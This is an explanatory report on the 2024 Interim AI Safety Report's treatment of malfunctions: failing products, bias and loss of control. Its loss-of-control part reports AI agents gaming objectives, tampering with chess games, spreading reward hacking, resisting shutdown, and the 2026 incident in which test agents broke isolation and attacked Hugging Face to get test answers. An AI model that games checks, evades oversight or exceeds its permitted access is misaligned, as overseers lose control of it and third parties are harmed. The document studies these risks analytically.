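# Malfunction risks and loss of control in the 2024 Interim AI Safety Report

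## What was the Interim Report, and what did it count as a malfunction?

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), or Interim Report, surveys research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and which technical methods could reduce that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and 75 experts contributed. The UK government published the report on 17 May 2024, the week before an international AI summit in Seoul, with a press release titled *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.

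Section 4.2 (pages 47 to 54 of the PDF edition) deals with "risks from malfunctions", meaning harm that AI causes even though its user intends none. It covers products that cannot do what people believe they can, biased outputs, and the possibility of society one day losing control of AI agents.

### Who wrote it

The project began at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments present agreed to support a report on the risks and capabilities of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the best then available. In its closing statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government named Bengio as Chair and promised publication before the next summit, which was about six months away. In a post on his website,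 *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio wrote that the inspiration was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.

A writing group of 16, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as lead writer, drafted the report with its scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio also belongs. Another 26 researchers were senior advisers. The remaining 32 contributors formed the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member, and both China and the United States took part. The Panel commented on the scope at the start and later on the full draft.

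In the foreword, Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing the report. No government had a veto, and much of that independence formally belonged to the Chair. The rules, which the UK set out in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the Chair appoint the writers and make the final decisions on scope and wording, including where Panel members could not agree.

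The commissioning government was still closely involved. Its AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, which collated the Panel's comments and coordinated the resulting edits, and the Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat's formal power over the content was only advisory, so "complete" is defensible as a description of who decided, though it slightly understates the government's involvement.

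### The rules of evidence

The UK government's rules for the Interim Report called for a synthesis of existing literature and ruled out policy recommendations. According to the discussion summaries in the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a roundtable on loss of control at Bletchley had raised the idea of greater restrictions on some frontier development, or potentially even a pause. The Interim Report covered the same risk six months later, but because of the ban on recommendations it could not evaluate whether such steps made sense.

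Because the field moves quickly, the writers accepted work without peer review. They asked for "high-quality" sources instead, and listed what would count towards quality:

- an original contribution that advances the field
- thorough and accurate engagement with earlier literature
- discussion of possible objections in good faith
- a clear description of the methods and a critical discussion of that choice
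- a clear statement of the limitations
- influence in the scientific community

The Interim Report does not specify whether a source had to meet all six criteria or only some. Influence is also an odd criterion, since influential work can be wrong.

Companies had no formal part in the drafting. In a closing note, Bengio explained that the team had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and had taken input from only a very few civil society organisations. The report still cites company research, because much of the research on advanced models comes from the firms that build them. An asterisk marks each reference that an AI company published, and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. The exclusion of company representatives was not quite complete, since the contributor list gives Sony Group as the affiliation of Hiroaki Kitano, Japan's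 nominee to the Panel.

The policy on companies did not last. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thanked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry reviewers of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full successor to the Interim Report.

Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their differing views noted in the published version, and one member did. The rules did not give the writers or the senior advisers this option, so any disagreement among them could be expressed only in the text itself, in phrases like "some experts believe".

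### What kind of AI it covered

The Interim Report covers only general-purpose AI, which it defines by distinguishing models from systems. An AI model is the mathematical core of an application. An AI system combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app that ran on it is a system.

A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system counts as general-purpose if its core is such a model or a specialised model derived from one. The definition therefore includes a tool that screens job applications with an adapted language model, even though the tool performs only one task. It excludes a credit-scoring program that a bank trains from scratch only for that purpose, which is "narrow AI".

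An AI system can count as "general-purpose" even if all its tasks lie within one field, such as structural biology. The term is also much weaker than "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that would equal or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. The Interim Report focused on general-purpose systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, the leading models of early 2024.

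The Interim Report excludes narrow AI from its scope but still contains evidence about it in many places. Section 4.2, on bias, deliberately includes examples from narrow systems because research on bias goes back well before general-purpose AI.

AI agents matter mainly for the part on loss of control. The Interim Report defined them in its glossary as systems that can work through a task of several steps towards some broad goal with little or no human supervision. An agent might browse the internet, send emails or send instructions to physical equipment. One way to make an agent was to wrap a language model in a "scaffold", extra software that leaves the model itself unchanged. In AutoGPT, for example, the scaffold prompted GPT-4 to break a task into sub-tasks, assigned these to other copies of GPT-4, saved important information to a memory and provided access to the web.

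The Interim Report described the capabilities of the AI agents of that time as very limited and reported low scores on tests of complex, economically useful work. This part of the background has become outdated fastest. In the 2026 Report, which used evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

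### Three classes of risk

The Interim Report defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use covers scams, fake content, disinformation, hacking and weapons, where somebody intends the harm. In a malfunction, the system causes harm that the user did not intend. Systemic risks come from the widespread development and adoption of AI. They include job losses, a widening gap between countries that develop AI and countries that do not, dependence on a few suppliers, energy use, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. A system can add to systemic risk even when it works perfectly for everyone who uses it. For example, a good translation model may put translators out of work.

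Section 4.2 of the Interim Report, on malfunctions, leaves out some problems that would ordinarily count as malfunctions. A bug in one widely used model could make hospitals and banks fail at the same moment, but the report puts this under systemic risks because the damage spreads through market concentration. Models that leak personal details from their training data are also under systemic risks, in the part on privacy. Coding assistants that introduce security holes by accident appear under malicious use, in the part on cyberattacks. Conversely, the part of section 4.2 on loss of control mentions people who want to build uncontrolled agents on purpose.

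"Systemic" has a different meaning in the EU AI Act, where it refers to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2026. Loss of control could well count as systemic in that sense.

The Interim Report also lists seven technical and four societal "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that each make several risks more likely or more severe. Several of the technical factors bear directly on malfunctions. Developers cannot test a general-purpose system in every use people will find for it, they understand little of how models work inside, and they struggle to ensure that a system pursues the goal they intended. These factors appear in section 4.4, about ten pages after the failures they help explain in section 4.2.

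### Three unlike malfunctions

The evidence for the malfunction risks differs a great deal, and the Interim Report assesses each risk separately. Its executive summary gives an explicit verdict on bias and loss of control, but for products it only describes how harm can arise. The evidence that such harm had already occurred is in the section on products.

| Malfunction risk | When | The writers' assessment | Main kind of evidence |
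| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product functionality issues: people are mistaken or misled about what a product can do | Already occurring | No overall rating; reports of professional users who ran into trouble | Cases from real use, repeat tests of published scores |
| Bias: outputs or decisions skewed by characteristics such as race, gender, age, culture or disability | Already occurring | Well evidenced and unsolved | Many studies of deployed and experimental systems, some of them narrow AI |
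| Loss of control: society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm | Potential future scenario | Broad agreement that current systems lacked the capabilities; disagreement about plausibility, timing and how hard prevention would be | Mathematical models, early experiments, expert opinion |

These malfunctions also harm different people. When a product fails, it harms the person who relied on it and that person's clients or patients. Bias often harms people who never used the system, such as a job applicant whose CV a program ranked too low. Loss of control would affect society at large, though how badly is disputed.

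The risks in this class are grouped together only because the user intends no harm, so they need not share a cause or a remedy. With a product functionality issue, the model may be behaving as it always has, while people are mistaken about it. An agent that escaped control might be competently pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it, which would be a malfunction only from the point of view of the people who built it.

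Because the report groups bias with loss of control, readers who know the research on bias may assume that loss of control is equally well established, while readers who find loss of control far-fetched may discount the documented harms grouped with it. The report's separate assessments of these risks are the main protection against both mistakes.

### Where the classification came from, and what became of it

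The British process had covered loss of control before 2024. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, groups risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The summit also held a roundtable on loss of control, separate from the sessions on misuse and on the integration of AI into society.

The discussion paper was a direct precursor to the Interim Report. Bengio was one of the paper's eight outside reviewers, and three other reviewers, Paul Christiano, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, later became senior advisers to the report. The introductions to the two documents open with the same sentence.

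The Interim Report kept much of the discussion paper's treatment of loss of control. In the discussion paper, the UK government named two routes to it, which could reinforce each other: people hand over more and more important decisions to AI, or AI systems actively seek influence and reduce human control. The Interim Report includes both routes. It also lists the same capabilities that would make the risk worse, namely manipulation or persuasion, hacking, and the ability of a system to copy itself and adapt, and adds the automation of AI research. Both documents say that systems of the time did not pose a significant risk of this kind, and warn that experts disagree about the future.

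The Interim Report's main change was to classify loss of control as one of three malfunctions, rather than one of three main headings as in the UK government's discussion paper. The other two malfunctions involved misleading advertising and bias from skewed training data. Bias had previously come under societal harms. The UK government had already observed in the discussion paper that discrimination by a model can be seen as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This links bias to loss of control better than the fact that the user meant no harm, but it does not cover products that work as built and disappoint people who expected more.

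The Interim Report's scheme also gave more weight to intent. The UK government had treated bad actors who instruct an AI system to reduce human control as a full category of the problem. These cases no longer fit naturally in a class for harm without intent, and the Interim Report reduced them to a sentence about actors with an interest in uncontrolled agents.

The malfunction category changed in later reports. In the 2025 Report, published that January, it covered reliability issues, bias and loss of control, according to the summary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety. In the 2026 Report, only reliability and loss of control remain. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed their scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel, a separate body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established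 in August 2025. Their narrower scope excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but they did not suggest that the problem of bias had been solved.

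## What did the report say about failing products and biased outputs?

Section 4.2.1 of the Interim Report covers product functionality issues, in which people expect too much of an AI product, rely on it too heavily, and are harmed when it fails.

### Four ways for a product to fail

The Interim Report reproduced a taxonomy of these failures from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji, Kumar and colleagues. Raji, the paper's first author, was also in the Interim Report's writing group.

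Raji and colleagues argue that policymakers, companies and even critics of AI tend to discuss its effects as if it worked, when often it doesn't. They call this the functionality assumption. They started from a journalists' repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They tagged each case with the element that had failed, then merged the tags into four groups.

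| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from Raji and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible task | No system could do the job, because the available data cannot reveal what the developer wants to predict | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced a method for inferring criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out a safety feature | Idaho set limits on disability support with a formula built on records so faulty that the state had to discard two-thirds of them |
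| Post-deployment failure | The system meets conditions, attackers or uses that its developers did not plan for | A language model in Google search presented advice on what not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do |
| Communication failure | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what the system can do | Amazon promoted its face recognition service with match thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said that police should use 95% or 99% |

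One case can involve several failures. In Idaho, people could appeal when the state cut their support. But the officials who heard the appeals felt they had no authority to question the formula's result, so the appeals process was useless as a safeguard.

The 283 cases show how AI products fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and publicised. They also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and nearly all the paper's examples involve narrow systems.

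The taxonomy's "impossible tasks" category fits general-purpose AI least well. Raji and colleagues meant tasks that no AI could ever perform. The Interim Report uses the term for tasks that a particular system cannot do, such as a language model answering questions about events after its training ended. The report acknowledged that access to databases had already made models better at this, but a task that becomes possible with an add-on was never impossible in the original sense. The difference matters to buyers because a product that current systems can't deliver may be worth waiting for, while one that no AI could deliver will never work.

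Raji and colleagues also called fears of humans losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". They argued that such fears depend on the assumption that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. The Interim Report took its framework for product failures from their paper and discussed loss of control four pages later.

### Why people misjudge what a product can do

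The writers gave three reasons:

- It is technically hard to design tests that represent everything a general-purpose system might do.
- Some failures appear only in real use, so even an informative test can miss them. Researchers had thoroughly evaluated how language models write code, for instance, yet experience with real use suggested that the models could introduce critical bugs that programmers overlook.
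- Companies may not explain a product's limitations to its users, or may advertise it misleadingly.

These problems are worse for general-purpose AI than for narrow AI. A company that sells a program for reading X-rays can at least test it on X-rays, but the developer of a chatbot cannot list in advance what people will use it for. The Interim AI Safety Report nevertheless considered substantial progress on restricting unsuitable uses feasible.

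### The bar exam

The Interim Report's main example is GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. When OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023, it announced a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The score was 298 out of 400, with half the marks for multiple-choice questions and half for essays.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, first took that score as given and examined the test takers it was compared with. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI did not document how it arrived at its percentile figure. The figure does match a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat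 takers and 284 first-time takers.

With a different comparison group, the same 298 points look far less impressive:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

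The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez modelled first-timers' scores as a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6. About 62% of that distribution lies below GPT-4's score, and 31% lies below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who passed, the model therefore beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results section agrees with this arithmetic.)

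Martínez then checked the score itself. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly over 50 runs, nearly matching the 75.7% in the original test. But the result varied with the prompt. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions and answers. Among people who passed, those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The essay score is less certain because the original graders departed from the official procedure.

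VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers behind the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. The two lowest rows do depend on statistical assumptions, but the July figure comes straight from a published chart and is already 22 points below the claim. Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence of skill at legal work, since the exam covers general law rather than any particular state's, and a model trained on vast amounts of text is in effect taking it open-book.

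### Lawyers and invented cases

According to the Interim Report, confidence in GPT-4's bar exam result led some lawyers to use it professionally, and lawyers who relied on such models suffered "severe professional consequences" for errors such as inaccurate citations. Lawyers were in fact penalized, but the evidence for the report's account is poor.

For the consequences, the writers cited *ChatGPT as an Artificial Lawyer?* (Tan, Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023). The researchers simulated three disputes between landlords and tenants in Quebec and asked ChatGPT for help as if they were the parties. ChatGPT invented legal provisions and court cases, and when they asked whether one of the cases was real, it said it was. The study is good evidence that the model made things up, but no practising lawyer took part and nobody was penalised.

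The best-known penalty came in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal case in New York about an injury on a flight, in which the plaintiff's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated. They filed the document on 1 March 2023, 13 days before GPT-4 came out, so GPT-4's bar exam result cannot have persuaded them to trust ChatGPT either. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and relatives, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

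This is a clear example of a product functionality issue, because Schwartz misunderstood what kind of thing the product was. Judge P. Kevin Castel was more concerned with how the lawyers behaved once the cases were questioned. The airline's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find the cases, and the court ordered copies in April. Schwartz and his colleague submitted excerpts of the fake decisions and did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May. Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He noted that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the truth early.

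Others made the same mistake despite the publicity about the case. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) found that it held 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

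The total has thus tripled in less than ten months. More people now use models in court and judges know what to look for, so the increase does not mean that models have become worse. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no errors, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It leaves out invented cases that a lawyer caught before filing or that nobody caught, and it includes a few entries in which AI use was only alleged. Many of the recent entries concern people who represented themselves.

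Specialised legal products reduce the problem but don't remove it. Many of them use retrieval, which means they look up documents and then write an answer based on them. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In April 2026 alone, US courts penalised several lawyers over invented cases that Charlotin traces to LexisNexis products or to CoCounsel, a legal assistant.

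### How bias gets in

Section 4.2.2 of the Interim Report names several causes of bias, the most familiar being training data. Language models learn mainly from digitised books and websites, which are overwhelmingly in English and leave out oral traditions. As a result, the models work less reliably and less safely for people underrepresented in the data.

Developers add bias through their own choices, such as what a system should predict, and can also add it through human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If the raters are an unrepresentative group, their preferences will be unrepresentative too. The report cited studies in which this training had made models more politically biased, and others in which the raters' judgements were inconsistent.

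Deploying a product too early exposes the public to its remaining faults. Raji and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of hospitals used before outside researchers tested it and found it poorly calibrated in other hospitals.

Leaving race or gender out of the input does not eliminate bias, because a model can infer them from other features. Image generators, for example, produced stereotypes even when the prompt mentioned no demographic group. The Interim AI Safety Report concluded that bias remained unsolved despite years of research and companies' strong interest in avoiding scandals.

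### How good was the evidence on bias?

The Interim Report cites a classic study, *Gender Shades* (2018), for racial bias in facial recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The report's description is slightly inaccurate, because the programs classified faces by gender and did not identify anyone, and the gap depended on race and gender together.

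Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), traced racial bias to a design choice. US health systems used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. It ranked them by predicted health costs as a stand-in for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients too low a priority. Correcting this would have raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

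The writers were right to cite this study for biased access to health care, but they also cited it for the claim that text-generating models perpetuate race-based medicine, although the algorithm generated no text. The study would have been ideal support for another claim in the same sentence, that AI underestimates the needs of patients from marginalised groups. For that claim they cited two other papers, one of them about predicting reoffending.

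The interim report gives weaker evidence of bias against older job seekers. It cites a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The agency alleged in 2022 that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. If so, the software discriminated by age because a person had written that rule, not because a model had learned it, so the case doesn't support the report's suggestion that age bias may come from skewed training data.

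The Interim AI Safety Report cited a 2023 investigation of the insurer Cigna by the news organisation ProPublica as evidence that AI disproportionately denies insurance claims from disabled people. Cigna's system checked whether a patient's diagnosis matched a list of accepted tests and procedures, and doctors then signed off rejections in batches without opening the files. The investigation does not establish that disabled people fared worse than others, or that the system used machine learning.

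The harm to actual patients or job applicants that the Interim Report documents usually came from narrow AI or an ordinary program. Its evidence on general-purpose AI mostly concerned text and images that models produced, such as reference letters that described women and men in stereotyped terms. The report mainly described what "may" happen when language models are used in hiring and lending. Its overall conclusion about bias was sound, but in 2024 it had much less evidence of general-purpose AI making biased decisions about real people.

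Later work has begun to fill that gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had leading language models screen job candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work in earlier, artificial tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what one would expect if they had simply absorbed prejudice from their training data.

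The courts have moved more slowly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant argues that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminates by age and on other grounds. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. The decision did not settle whether the software discriminates.

### From functionality to reliability

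The 2025 Report renamed "product functionality issues" as "reliability issues", which shifts the emphasis to a property of the system itself. A functionality issue, as the Interim Report defined it, depends on a mismatch between a product and what people believe about it, so honest advertising could fix it without any change to the model. The 2026 Report kept the new name but had no separate section on bias because its scope was narrower.

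In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objected to the new emphasis. Dobbe argues that reliability belongs to a component, such as a model, while safety belongs to the whole system of people, rules and machines around it. A reliable component can be part of an unsafe system, as when accurate face recognition helps a government persecute a minority. Flying can be safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots train for sudden changes and receive updated measurements.

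The face recognition example is not ideal, since the Interim Report would class persecution as malicious use. Dobbe's other complaint applies directly to the malfunction class, which these reports define by what the *user* did not intend. Once developers know that a system fails in a certain way, they can foresee the harm, and Dobbe thinks that they and those who deploy the system, rather than lay users, should be responsible for preventing it.

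Invented citations are a good test of Dobbe's argument. ChatGPT was thoroughly unreliable in *Mata v. Avianca*, but looking up each case before filing would have prevented the harm. Schwartz looked for one, could not find it, and cited it anyway. The opposing lawyers and the judge caught the fakes before they could affect the outcome. So far this supports Dobbe, because the safeguards that failed and the ones that worked were all outside the model.

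But those safeguards can be overwhelmed, and sometimes the people who should provide them use AI too. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. The next month the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as users of AI. Reliability may not be the same as safety, but people still have to catch the cases that models invent.

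## By what steps did the report think control could be lost?

Section 4.2.3 of the Interim Report covers AI agents that act on their own and the possibility that people could one day be unable to stop them.

The Interim Report calls an AI system controllable when humans can meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour. It defines loss of control as a situation in which society as a whole can no longer constrain some advanced agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. A company that loses track of an agent for a week and then shuts it down has lacked control for a time, but this does not meet the report's definition of loss of control. The report says that a lack of control makes various harms much more likely, but does not consider it harmful in itself.

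They did not number the steps of their argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Developers build agents that can plan and act on their own.
2. Some of these agents pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Many goals give an agent a reason to resist human interference.
4. People hand important decisions over to agents.
5. Certain capabilities make the result hard to reverse.

Not every step depends on the one before it. Heavy delegation could weaken human control even if no agent resisted, and an agent with the wrong goal could do damage with access nobody gave it. The report qualified its claims about every step.

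### More capable agents

The report judged the risk of losing control of any known system to be negligible, so its argument starts from a forecast about future ones. Companies and researchers hoped to build agents that could carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight, and some researchers had come to think that this could happen sooner than they once expected. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about loss of control decades ago.

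### Goals that nobody intended

Developers cannot directly give a model a goal, so they reward a measurable result that stands in for what they want. The model may then find a way to earn the reward without doing what the developers want, which is called objective gaming.

The report gives the example of widely used language models that adjusted their stated views to match the user's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages this because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Suppose a user insists that a correct date is wrong. A model that agrees may get a better rating than one that repeats the correct date. The agreeing model then does well on the goal it was trained for, which is high ratings, but badly on the accuracy its developers wanted.

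The 2024 Interim AI Safety Report concluded that it was unclear whether more capable systems would be harder to control. Researchers had observed that gaming can become more common as systems improve, because a more capable system can find more ways to reach an objective. Such a system might also competently pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike its training, though the report called this only a hypothesised concern. However, better tools for training and oversight had made some recent, more capable models easier to control, and more capable models were less likely to behave incoherently in unfamiliar situations.

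The finding about incoherence is only partly reassuring. A model that produces nonsense in an unfamiliar situation is unreliable and unlikely to carry out a long plan, but removing the nonsense makes the model more useful without making its goal more likely to be right.

Later experiments support the concern about gaming. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a test in which Palisade Research told two OpenAI models to win at chess against a program they could not beat fairly. The older model, o1-preview, tried to tamper with the game in 36% of its runs, and the newer o3 did so in 88%. The test covered only two models and one game, so it cannot establish a general trend.

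Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a much larger sample of 20,111 agents running on six leading models. ("Reward hacking" is another name for objective gaming.) Among agents told that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The Interim Report discussed gaming as a problem within each system and did not consider that it might spread between agents.

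### Why an agent might resist interference

A wrong goal would matter less if people could always switch the agent off. The report cited several mathematical models in which many idealised agents would try to stop people from switching them off.

One of these results comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a small version of it, an agent can end up in any of four states, one that requires it to accept shutdown and three that require it to avoid shutdown. The agent's goal is a random score for each state. Each state is equally likely to score highest, so an agent that plans perfectly will avoid shutdown in three cases out of four.

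Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Shutdown gets the top score in 6 of them, so the agent would avoid shutdown in the other 18. If there were 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the agent would avoid it in 99 cases out of 100. This doesn't require a survival instinct, because shutting down rules out most of the states that might have the highest score.

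The writers noted that this mathematics differs greatly from real AI because developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose training made accepting shutdown the best option under nine of every ten goals it might plausibly produce. The agent would then accept shutdown nine times in ten, however many alternatives it had. How reassuring this is depends on how precisely training can select goals, and objective gaming is a reason to doubt that precision.

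In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when an agent accepts shutdown. Their robot has the goal of doing what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on an action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance on it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows which case is true will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is best because the person's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

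This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and disappears when the robot is certain. It also depends on the person's judgement. With the same payoffs, a robot that is 95% sure of being right gains from waiting only if the person chooses wrongly less than 5% of the time. The result assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person, and a robot with a fixed goal of its own has no such reason to wait.

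The report also cited "Instrumental divergence" (2024), in which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed, for the sake of argument, that an agent's goals are random. Gallow found that rational agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more choices later. Gallow found no general lean towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, which other writers had also expected. A random goal might, for example, be best served in a world where the agent no longer exists.

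Gallow concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. But Turner's result also describes a tendency to keep options open, so calling one work an objection to the other overstates their disagreement. Neither establishes how often keeping options open would mean resisting people in practice.

The interim report cited one mathematical finding and some early experiments for more realistic conditions, which it described as weak support. It also mentioned AI systems that had learned, without being prompted, to create false beliefs in others because this helped with a goal. In July 2026, the UN Panel's first general report found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

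### Handing over decisions

The 2024 Interim AI Safety Report expected economic pressure to favour automation even where its effects might be bad. People who relied too heavily on AI agents would then find them harder to oversee. The concern was greatest for decisions in government, the military and the courts.

This step is conditional, because the risk rises if people entrust agents with critical responsibilities, and the economic pressure to do so prevails only if nobody intervenes. It therefore depends less on technical discoveries than the other steps do, and societies could decide against it. The lawyers who submitted cases invented by ChatGPT show how easily people skip a check when a system seems competent, though they were relying on the chatbot for research and gave it no power to act.

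### Harm that is hard to reverse

The writers named four capabilities that could raise the risk disproportionately and described them all as "currently limited". By late 2026 that description was out of date for at least the first three:

- Finding and exploiting software flaws could get an agent past the barriers around it. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. By July, other OpenAI models had used previously unknown flaws to break into a real company.
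- Persuasion could help an agent talk people out of stopping it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence.
- Automating AI research could make systems more capable before safety work catches up. AI agents now do part of this work at the companies that develop them, and OpenAI has a system for monitoring the coding agents its own staff use.
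- Autonomous replication could leave copies running after people shut down the original. Here the evidence is thinnest. The agents in the July break-in did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, though this does not establish that they could not have done so.

Even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be a catastrophe. The report compared it to computer viruses, which are almost impossible to eradicate and have long spread in large numbers without making the internet collapse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same distinction. It rates scenarios on one scale for how many people they harm and how badly, and on another for how difficult the harm is to interrupt.

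An ordinary computer virus exploits flaws its creator knew about, so defenders can study it and fix them, but an agent that finds new flaws by itself could adapt to the fixes. The report acknowledged scenarios in which advanced agents cause catastrophic harm, especially if humans stand in the way of their goals, but stressed that these remained hypothetical.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could attack software and had left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then searched other companies'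 systems for the answers to the test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The UN Panel's 21 September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined the case and noted that no human had directed the individual steps.

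The incident is strong evidence for objective gaming. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but their written reasoning referred to a further check they had read about online, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

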